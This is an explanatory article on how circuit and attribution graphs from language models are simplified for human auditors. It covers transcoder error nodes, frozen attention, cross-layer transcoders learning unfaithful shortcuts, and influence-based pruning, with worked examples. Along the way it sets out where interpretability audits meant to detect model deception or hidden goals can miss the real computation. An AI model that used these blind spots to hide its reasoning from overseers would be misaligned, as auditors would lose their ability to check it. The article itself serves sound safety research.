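# How Much Fidelity Is Lost When Circuit Graphs Are Simplified for Human Auditors

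## From a full computation to a diagram a person can read

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. One of its main products is the circuit graph, a diagram whose nodes stand for parts of a language model and whose arrows show how those parts affect one another as the model produces an answer. Much of the interest in these graphs comes from AI safety. An auditor, someone who has to judge how or why a model behaved as it did, might use one to look for deception or a hidden goal that the model's written answer does not reveal.

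A complete graph is too big to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore delete weak nodes and edges, merge similar nodes and draw what remains as a few labelled boxes. Each step loses information, and "fidelity" is the usual word for how well the simplified graph still matches the model.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. At each token position it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads and an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"), and both add their output to the stream, which makes the stream a running total. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding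 AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h is the residual stream and h′ is the same stream once attention has added its part. Circuit research leans heavily on those plus signs. Because contributions simply add up, a researcher can ask how much of some later quantity came from each earlier component.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes attention heads as mixing information across tokens and the MLP as transforming each token's numbers separately. A head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much the current position takes from each earlier one, and then copies information according to those weights. An MLP is a bank of neurons. It multiplies the stream into a larger set of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each of them (setting negatives to zero, for example),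 and multiplies the result back down to the stream's original size.

A graph of neurons is hard to label because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a dictionary of features to use as the nodes instead. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. People name a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.

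The most important kind of dictionary here is the transcoder, a stand-in for the MLP layers. It learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with only a few of its many features active at once. A per-layer transcoder writes to one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to its own layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model. Most later work follows the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the AI company Anthropic. The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's production models. The research model's largest CLT had an average of 88 active features per token.

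### Two families of graph

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues divide circuit research into work on a single prompt and work on a whole task. The two use different nodes, edges and tests of success, so a measurement of fidelity loss in one does not apply to the other.

For a single prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph. It has four types of node:

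- token nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at each token position;
- error nodes, which hold whatever part of the original MLP output the transcoder failed to reproduce;
- output nodes, one for each likely next token.

Edges run from tokens, features and errors to features and outputs. The strength of an edge from source s to target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

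where a_s is how active the source is on this prompt and w_{s→t} is the weight of the connection between the two. The total input to a feature is just the sum of its incoming edges. To take invented numbers, if one source has activity 4 and weight 0.5, and another has activity 1 and weight −0.5, the target receives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This tidy arithmetic holds only because the method treats the model's attention patterns on the prompt as fixed, along with some rescaling factors. Within those limits an edge is an exact share of a feature's input, which is a good deal more than most diagrams of neural networks can offer.

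An attribution graph covers only one prompt. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They treat each graph as a source of hypotheses that further experiments have to confirm. By the time of the review, users of Neuronpedia, a public website for this kind of analysis, had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs.

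To find a task circuit, a researcher starts with a dataset of prompts that all exercise the same ability, then removes nodes or edges for as long as the model can still do the task. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and sometimes single neurons. The most studied example uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers picked out by hand a set of components in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that is meant to perform this task. These nodes are parts of the original model, so the graph doesn't rely on a transcoder, but attention heads don't come with readable labels, and somebody has to work out what each one does.

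### One prompt from raw graph to diagram

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the acronym of a made-up organisation, which the model could not have memorised. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG".

The raw graph for a prompt like this has a node for every active feature at every position. With around a hundred active features per token, even eight or so tokens produce many hundreds of nodes, and nearly any node can have an edge to any later one, so nobody tries to read the raw graph.

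The next version is the pruned graph. An algorithm estimates how much each node and edge contributes to the output, directly or through other nodes, and deletes those that contribute least. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500, though both ratios vary with the length of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that pruning loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, by their own measure. A pruned graph is still hard to read, since it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

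A person does the rest by hand. For example, three of the features active on the word "Digital" respond to that word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and all that matters about them for this prompt is that "digital" begins with D. The researchers therefore merged them into one box, called a supernode, and did the same with other features in the graph. The box labelled "say D_" contains six features, while the one labelled "say _A" contains only one.

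The finished diagram has three main paths, one from each of "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's box has an arrow to a box that promotes the word's first letter in the right position. These lead to a "say DAG" box and to the output, with "say DA_" as a further step on the way. Two more boxes, one for being inside an acronym and one for an acronym that begins with N, push towards the same answer. Someone new to the field can follow the diagram in a minute.

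The researchers then tested the diagram on the original model. They reversed the sign of the features' activity in one box at a time and measured the effect on the other boxes. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, consistent with the arrows, and "say DA_" dropped when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Other arrows were harder to confirm. Reversing "say _A" at its ordinary strength barely changed the output, and a clear effect appeared only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the box containing only one feature and partly to its affecting the output only through "say DA_".

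The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the method does not explain. An auditor relying on the diagram alone would conclude that the word hardly matters.

Other groups now follow much the same routine. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that implements it for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user chooses how much influence to keep, and the software prunes the graph. The user then clicks through the remaining nodes, pins the important ones, groups and labels them, and finally changes some feature activities in the model to check the interpretation.

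*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time to annotate one graph fully by hand at one to two researcher-hours. The figure comes from Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which makes a slightly narrower claim. It says that a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation sometimes takes longer. These times apply only when the method works, and the study reports satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

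The hours spent annotating a graph by hand produce a small diagram. Patel and colleagues examined 15 hand-annotated graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found an average of about 34 features in between six and seven groups. They also showed that a language model can do the grouping for between a few cents and about 60 cents a graph, so human time may soon stop being the main constraint, though the graphs would still be shrunk.

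### Removing a part to see what it does

Most measurements of fidelity rely on ablation, in which a researcher replaces the activity of some part of the model and observes how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes several options for this value, three of which are in common use. The sentence about John and Mary can illustrate all three.

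Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attention head adds 5 points to the model's score for "Mary" as the next word. Of these, 3 points come from the head raising the scores of people's names in general, which it does on every sentence of this form. The other 2 are specific to "Mary".

- **Zero ablation** replaces the head's output with zeros. "Mary" loses all 5 points, including the 3 that have nothing to do with choosing between John and Mary.
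- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average output over many sentences of the same form with different names. The push towards names in general survives, and "Mary" loses only the 2 points.
- **Resampling** substitutes the head's output from one other sentence, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". "Mary" again loses about 2 points, but now the head may also push towards "Nora", so the model receives a wrong signal where mean ablation would give it a bland one.

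Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value, and using it can put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Mean ablation and resampling keep the model closer to its usual range. They delete only the information that varies between the sentences, which is often what the researcher wants to isolate. A circuit found this way therefore explains which name the model predicts but omits whatever makes it predict a name at all.

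The choice of ablation method sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned "off-by-one addition" from examples, so that 3 + 3 gives 7. Ablating the responsible attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition on 100% of test cases, whether the method was zero ablation, mean ablation or a replacement value specific to each prompt. But Miller and colleagues found that the scores of well-known circuits vary greatly with the details of the ablation.

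A researcher can also ablate the circuit itself to test whether the behaviour depends on it, or ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. In the literature, faithfulness means how closely the output of the second test matches the full model's output.

### Three meanings of fidelity

People who ask whether a simplified graph is faithful may mean any of three questions, and a good answer to one is little help in answering the others.

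The easiest kind of fidelity to measure is whether the simplified graph gives the same output as the full model. For task circuits, the faithfulness score measures this directly. For attribution graphs, matching the model's output can be uninformative, because error nodes fill every gap that the transcoder leaves. Before pruning, the model that the graph describes therefore reproduces the original's output exactly on the prompt being analyzed, even if the transcoder is poor. So researchers look at how much of the computation the readable nodes account for and how much is left to the error nodes.

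Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether a simplified version uses the same steps as the original model. Two procedures can reach the same answer by different steps. In the sentence about John and Mary, "pick the name that appears only once" and "pick the second name mentioned" both give "Mary". If the sentence is changed so that Mary buys the flowers, the first rule gives "John" while the second still gives "Mary". Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. To test for shared steps, researchers can disturb the model and check that the effects spread as the graph predicts, as they did with the boxes of the acronym diagram.

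The labels and boxes an auditor reads can mislead even when the underlying graph is accurate. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues judged from text examples alone that one feature represented sums ending in 5. It actually represented an earlier step in the calculation, the pairing of a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature against every possible two-digit sum. Features related to refusal or harmful requests can't be checked this way, and these are closer to what a safety auditor would read.

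For an audit the reader's conclusion is what finally counts, yet measurements of it are the hardest to come by. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to show how understandable an explanation is and to pay less attention to whether it is true, which rewards explanations that persuade. Their proposed remedy is to test people directly. One group sees the explanation and another does not, both predict what the model will do on new inputs, and the explanation's value is the difference in their accuracy:

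P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The formula gives a graph no credit for looking clear. If a tidy diagram leads readers to make confident wrong predictions, the result is negative, which means they would have predicted better without it.

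## What is missing before any pruning

The graph is incomplete even before pruning, so a gap in a pruned graph may not come from the pruning. The transcoder reproduces the MLP layers imperfectly, the method takes attention patterns as given, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent several steps of computation as one.

### Matching the output with error terms

Each feature in a CLT has an encoder, which reads the residual stream at the feature's own layer and sets how active the feature is, and a separate decoder for each layer that it writes to. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

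ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k lists the activities of the features at layer k and D_{k→ℓ} holds their decoder weights for layer ℓ. Training pushes ŷ_ℓ towards the MLP's true output y_ℓ at every layer, while a penalty keeps most features inactive.

To run the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues leave attention unchanged and replace every MLP output with ŷ_ℓ. The CLT then receives a residual stream altered by its own earlier errors, which never happened in training, and errors can build up from layer to layer. The replacement model is often too inaccurate to explain a particular answer.

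They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the gap y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ at every layer and token. Then they hold the patterns and factors fixed and add the gaps back in as constants, which are the error nodes of the attribution graph. With these constants in place, every internal value matches the original model's exactly.

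An invented example shows why this doesn't guarantee the same steps. Suppose an MLP's output in some direction is 10 and the CLT reproduces 8 of it. The error term adds the missing 2, so the total is right. When a researcher suppresses an earlier feature, the MLP's output in the original model falls to 4, but the CLT's reconstruction only falls to 7. The error term is still 2, so the local replacement model gives 9 where the original gives 4. The researcher couldn't have predicted this from the perfect match on the undisturbed prompt, because the error terms guarantee that match however poor the CLT is.

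### How large the reconstruction gap is

The replacement model without error terms, in which the CLT has to do the MLPs' work unaided, is a better guide to how much the CLT captures. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. This is a harsh test, since a bad error at any layer can spoil the answer. The prompts were also harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with under 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. Agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

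Reconstruction error measures the gap one layer at a time, using the original model's activity as input. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the Haiku CLT had three times as many features and more than twice as many active on each token.

Newer figures for open models are no better. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The standard training recipe left 32.2% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained. Their method, which fixes the total number of active features per token while the split across layers is learned during training, reduced this to 27.1%. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report that their CLTs explain about 70–80% of the variation in two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

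| Model | CLT features | Active per token | Error or unexplained variation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, standard recipe | about 1.2 million | 452 | 32.2% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, shared budget | about 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% | Zhuo and colleagues |

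The rows are only roughly comparable, because the CLTs differ greatly in size and the two teams may not normalise the error in the same way. The averages also hide large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the Qwen model the same number of active features, the unexplained share was about 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the layers draw on a common total instead lowered the unexplained share in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. In the models that Ameisen's team studied, the early layers mostly hold features for particular words and the late layers mostly hold features for particular outputs, while more abstract features are common in the middle. If Qwen is similar, its CLT is least accurate in the layers where abstract features are common, which are the ones an auditor would most want to examine.

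The 27% of variation left unexplained, though, can't be read as the share of behaviour that is missing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a rival replacement model from the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones on each token and training a simple linear correction for the output. Across several models, this reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on those probabilities. Still, it suggests that some of what a transcoder is trained to reproduce makes little difference to the model's behaviour, and a small remaining error could equally matter a great deal.

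The error nodes that hold this missing activity have no inputs and no label, so an auditor who traces a path back to one has to stop there. On unusual text, such as a disguised request for malware, nearly all of the nodes on the prompt's tokens can be error nodes.

### Where the model looked, and why

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it traces what each head copies but not why the head attended where it did. This hardly matters for some prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues write that the omission can leave their graphs "essentially useless" when the main thing to explain is why heads attend where they do.

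Their simplest example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This is accurate but uninformative, since anyone could guess that the model got the name from the earlier sentence. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out "Sally" among all the other words, which is the part that needs explaining. Researchers already knew the likely answer from much smaller models, in which some attention heads attend to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. In this prompt, the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after the earlier "Aunt".

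The multiple-choice example is more worrying. The model must choose the year World War II ended from the options A) 1776, B) 1945 and C) 1865. It answers B, which the graph attributes to features on the token "B". An auditor can't tell from the graph how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, or whether it used that information at all.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial repair. A head scores each earlier position before deciding how much to take from it, and the score is a product of the activity at the two positions:

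score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that is attending, x_k is the stream at the position it may attend to, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If both streams are sums of features, the product expands into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for constants and errors. A researcher can then sort the terms by size to see which pairs contributed most to the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so that a reader knows which heads to examine.

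For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this shows that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. "Sally" has a feature for being an aunt's or uncle's name because earlier heads moved information from "Aunt" to the name after it. To test this, the researchers removed the feature from the score calculation in a selected set of heads, roughly 3–10% of the total. The model then produced generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They needed this many heads because others seemed to compensate when the first ones stopped attending. When the researchers held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, removing the feature from fewer than half as many heads was enough.

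On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. They generally attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing this feature on B and adding it to A or C changed the model's answer. So the later graph contains the step an auditor would want to see, but the step before it is still unclear. The "correct answer" feature seems to draw on features for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hide how they combine.

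Another of their examples shows that it can matter which head carries an edge. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, a feature for judging the statement gets strong input from features on the word "banana", and no difference in those inputs explains the opposite answers. But different heads carry them, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another set when it doesn't. Someone who saw only the features and edges couldn't tell why the answers differ.

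The repair has drawbacks. Between two distant transcoder features there are exponentially many routes through attention heads, too many to list. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders for this purpose. Sparse autoencoders re-describe the residual stream at each layer but do not replace the MLPs. Edges that pass through an MLP are therefore no longer the exact linear shares they were in the original graphs, and they may hold only for very similar inputs. The method also explains a head's score for each position but not the competition between positions, so a person has to search by hand for why a head ignored some other word. As of March 2026, the open-source library from Draye and colleagues still computed its graphs with fixed attention and listed attention as future work.

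A standard graph also omits features that stay inactive, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and it answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but a researcher has to suspect something of the kind before making such a comparison.

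### Several layers drawn as one step

Models often compute the same thing repeatedly. In many models, the residual stream grows across layers, and each layer rescales it before reading it, so old information fades unless later layers write it again. A model might therefore strengthen its representation of "Copenhagen" in successive layers. Per-layer transcoders represent each repetition as a separate node, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace the whole chain with a single early feature that writes to all the later layers.

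A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes graphs easier to follow. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from prompt to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph includes a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT folds into features at layer 1. If a per-layer transcoder misses one link in a chain, the reader can't trace the path back any further. A CLT avoids this problem where it replaces the chain with a single feature.

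But the same CLT graph also lost a substantive interaction. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues note that this is a failure only to the extent that the loop exists in the original model, because the per-layer graph is also based on a stand-in for that model. Settling such questions requires a network whose workings are known in advance.

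### A two-step circuit rewritten as single steps

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, made one by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

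- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). When the inputs in each pair differ, i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and in every other case i is 0. The true circuit has two steps, first from the inputs to e, f, g and h, and then from those to i.

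The researchers trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced each layer's output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read only e, f, g and h and became active only when the expression was true, just like the real neuron. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT used no second-layer features, and its eight working features in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four each detected a pair whose two inputs were equal and cancelled the values that would have been wrong.

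A graph based on this CLT would have arrows from the inputs to the four intermediate values and from the inputs directly to the answer, but none from the intermediate values to the answer. An auditor would conclude that the intermediate values don't affect the answer. But in the real network the answer depends only on these values, and cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the model.

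The penalty that keeps features sparse helps to explain why this happens. For one feature on one token, Ameisen's team set it to

λ · tanh(c · ‖D‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activity, ‖D‖ is the length of all its decoders joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. Lengths combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a total length of √9 = 3, while nine features that each write to one layer have lengths adding up to 9. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so once a feature is strongly active, further decoders cost next to nothing. If training caps the number of active features directly, as Zhuo and colleagues do, they cost nothing at all. Some first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer, and it is cheaper to have them do later work as well than to switch on new features further up.

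A lookup table normally needs far more entries than a step-by-step method, which should discourage a CLT from learning one. But the toy network had only 16 possible inputs, so its table was tiny. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be impractical in a real language model. Their result shows that a CLT can replace a step-by-step method with a lookup table, but not how often this happens.

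### Signs of the same thing in language models

If CLTs move computation into early layers, more of their features should be active there. In GPT-2, Lange and colleagues found that a CLT often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders with matched training had similar numbers in every layer. The Qwen CLT from Zhuo's team fits the prediction only partly. Its third layer had more active features than its low error seemed to require, and its last layer averaged less than one per token because features from earlier layers already reconstructed part of that layer's output. But the number of active features peaked at layer 16, so this CLT had not moved all of the computation into early layers.

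In cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graphs for a few dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while in per-layer transcoder graphs it built up steadily with depth. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, and differences in training may explain some of the contrast.

Their most detailed case is a sentence from the MIT software licence, which many programs include word for word. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs of any kind. When the researchers suppressed the second group, the model said "selling" instead. The model made the same kind of switch in a licence they had invented. The verb features also appeared in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense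 verbs and in none of 20 controls. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT graph, where the answer came mostly from features for individual tokens in the first two layers.

One graph suggests that the model applies general grammar with a small correction for a text it has memorised, while the other suggests that it just looks the text up. The researchers concede that the CLT might be right in this case, because nobody knows the true circuit. The suppression experiments favour the per-layer account, but not decisively, because changing the activity in some direction can affect the output even if the model normally makes little use of that direction.

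When the researchers posted the work online, several readers questioned how much it proved. One asked to see inputs on which the toy CLT gave the wrong output, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two ways of multiplying numbers can agree on every input and still be different procedures. The reader's standard is probably more useful for most audits, since people usually study a mechanism to predict behaviour that nobody has tested. The toy experiment didn't address that standard because it used every permitted input for training.

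Another reader pointed out that a one-layer network can compute this function, and that the licence example might amount to one missed feature. The reply was that the real network uses two steps, and that missing features in the middle is the fault the theory predicts.

A third comment was about the remedy the researchers considered most promising, which is to penalize each decoder separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of 9 instead of 3. The reader had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and seen little change in how active features were spread across the layers. This is an informal report of a small experiment, but it is evidence against the Pythagorean discount being the main cause.

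### Per-layer transcoders as a standard of comparison

Much of this evidence treats per-layer transcoders as the more trustworthy of the two, but they have problems of their own. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, describes a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learns these two terms for each position. When Olah made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 in the rest, account for about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised the whole list and output the entire answer. The original network has no such feature and processes the three numbers separately. The transcoder learned it because using one feature is sparser than using three.

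The effect depended on the amount of repetition and the pressure towards sparsity. Software licences recur in training data, so a transcoder could memorise one even if the model has not. This is another reason to doubt the CLT-based account of the MIT example.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, each output responds only to its own input, but with the special feature, the first three outputs each respond to all three inputs. Adding a training penalty for such mismatches removed the special feature but left some ordinary ones slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where neurons help represent many unrelated features.

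Real transcoders are far from matching the MLPs they replace. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP, where 1 would mean they were identical up to scale. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely track a single MLP neuron. The other features on their own scored about 0.05 and were less likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random starting point.

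Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked briefly at two open CLTs and found that the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to be least like any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are not faithful. But the same pattern could appear even if the connections were faithful, because a concept that the model really builds up over several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

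Size often decides which kind of transcoder an auditor can use, because the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grows with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, includes per-layer transcoders for all five model sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs for only the two smallest, at 270 million and 1 billion. Anyone who uses that release to trace one of the larger models will get longer graphs, with a separate node for each repetition of a feature, and will have more to prune.

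## Pruning an attribution graph by influence

Whichever transcoder supplies the features, pruning software needs a rule for which nodes to keep. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence, a score that adds up a node's effect on the output over every path through the graph. Ranking nodes only by their direct edge to the output would understate the importance of those that act mainly through other nodes. In the acronym graph, for instance, the features on "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG".

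### From edge weights to influence

The software first replaces each edge weight with its absolute value, then divides each by the total for all edges into the same node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. A feature with inputs of 4 and −1, for example, gets 0.8 of its input from the first source and 0.2 from the second. Let N be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

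N covers single steps only. If a token supplies 0.8 of a feature's input and the feature supplies 0.6 of the output's, the two-step path from token to output has a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Multiplying N by itself gives the summed strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, N³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix M adds up paths of every length:

M = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

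where I is the identity matrix. Since edges only run forwards, the series ends at the longest path in the graph, and the expression on the right gives the whole sum at once.

A graph usually has several output nodes, one for each likely next token. The library from Hanna and colleagues includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. A node's influence is its average influence on these outputs, weighted by the probability the model gives each.

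A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from the output passes through it. The probability of each step is proportional to the shares in N. The walk ends at a token or an error node, because neither has any inputs.

The software sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together make up 80% of the total influence. It then scores each edge between the surviving nodes by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total edge score. A path through five nodes adds to the influence of all five, so the total influence counts long paths several times, and 80% of it is not the same as 80% of the output.

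Ablation tests give some evidence that this ranking picks out the right nodes. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72. These tests compared only the sizes of effects, because influence doesn't record their direction.

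### A small graph, pruned twice

An invented graph with three features and two tokens shows what the thresholds do. The output T receives +6 from feature A, −3 from feature B, which suppresses T, and +1 from an error node. A receives 4 from token x1 and 1 from token x2. B receives 2 from feature C and 2 from x2. C receives input only from x1. The absolute values of T's inputs sum to 10, so the shares are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for the error node.

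| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.63 | 31% |
| A | 0.6 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 75% |
| x2 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.27 | 88% |
| C | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | 95% |
| Error node | 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% |

In this example, the software never removes tokens. At a threshold of 0.8, it keeps A and B but removes C and the error node, so the graph no longer shows that x1 also helps suppress T through C and B. At 0.7, it removes B too, and the graph no longer shows any suppression. The reader sees one feature raising T by 6, when T's actual total is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4.

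The result for x2 is worse. This token supplies a fifth of A's input and half of B's, so in the full graph it adds 1.2 to T through A and subtracts 1.5 through B, for a net effect of −0.3. Removing B leaves only the positive route, so a reader would conclude that x2 supports the answer when it slightly counts against it.

The exact wording of the rule can also change which nodes are kept. The pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues keeps nodes while the running share is at or below the threshold, so at 0.7 it stops before B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the smallest set of top nodes that reaches the threshold, so it would keep B. On a real graph, one node at the boundary will usually matter much less than in this example.

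The 98% edge threshold removes no edges here because the weakest edge left after the cut at 0.8, from x2 to A, accounts for about 7% of the total edge score.

### Scoring what is left

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation the readable nodes account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a reader can trace back to tokens without meeting an error node, which is the probability that the backward walk ends at a token. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence.

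In the unpruned example the walk runs into the error node 10% of the time, so the replacement score is 0.90. Only T has any input from an error node. With a weight of 1 for T and each feature's influence as its own weight, completeness is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15) = 0.95

The completeness score gives partial credit for paths that contain error nodes. An error node near the far end of a long path makes the whole path count against the replacement score, but it affects completeness only through the inputs of the node it feeds.

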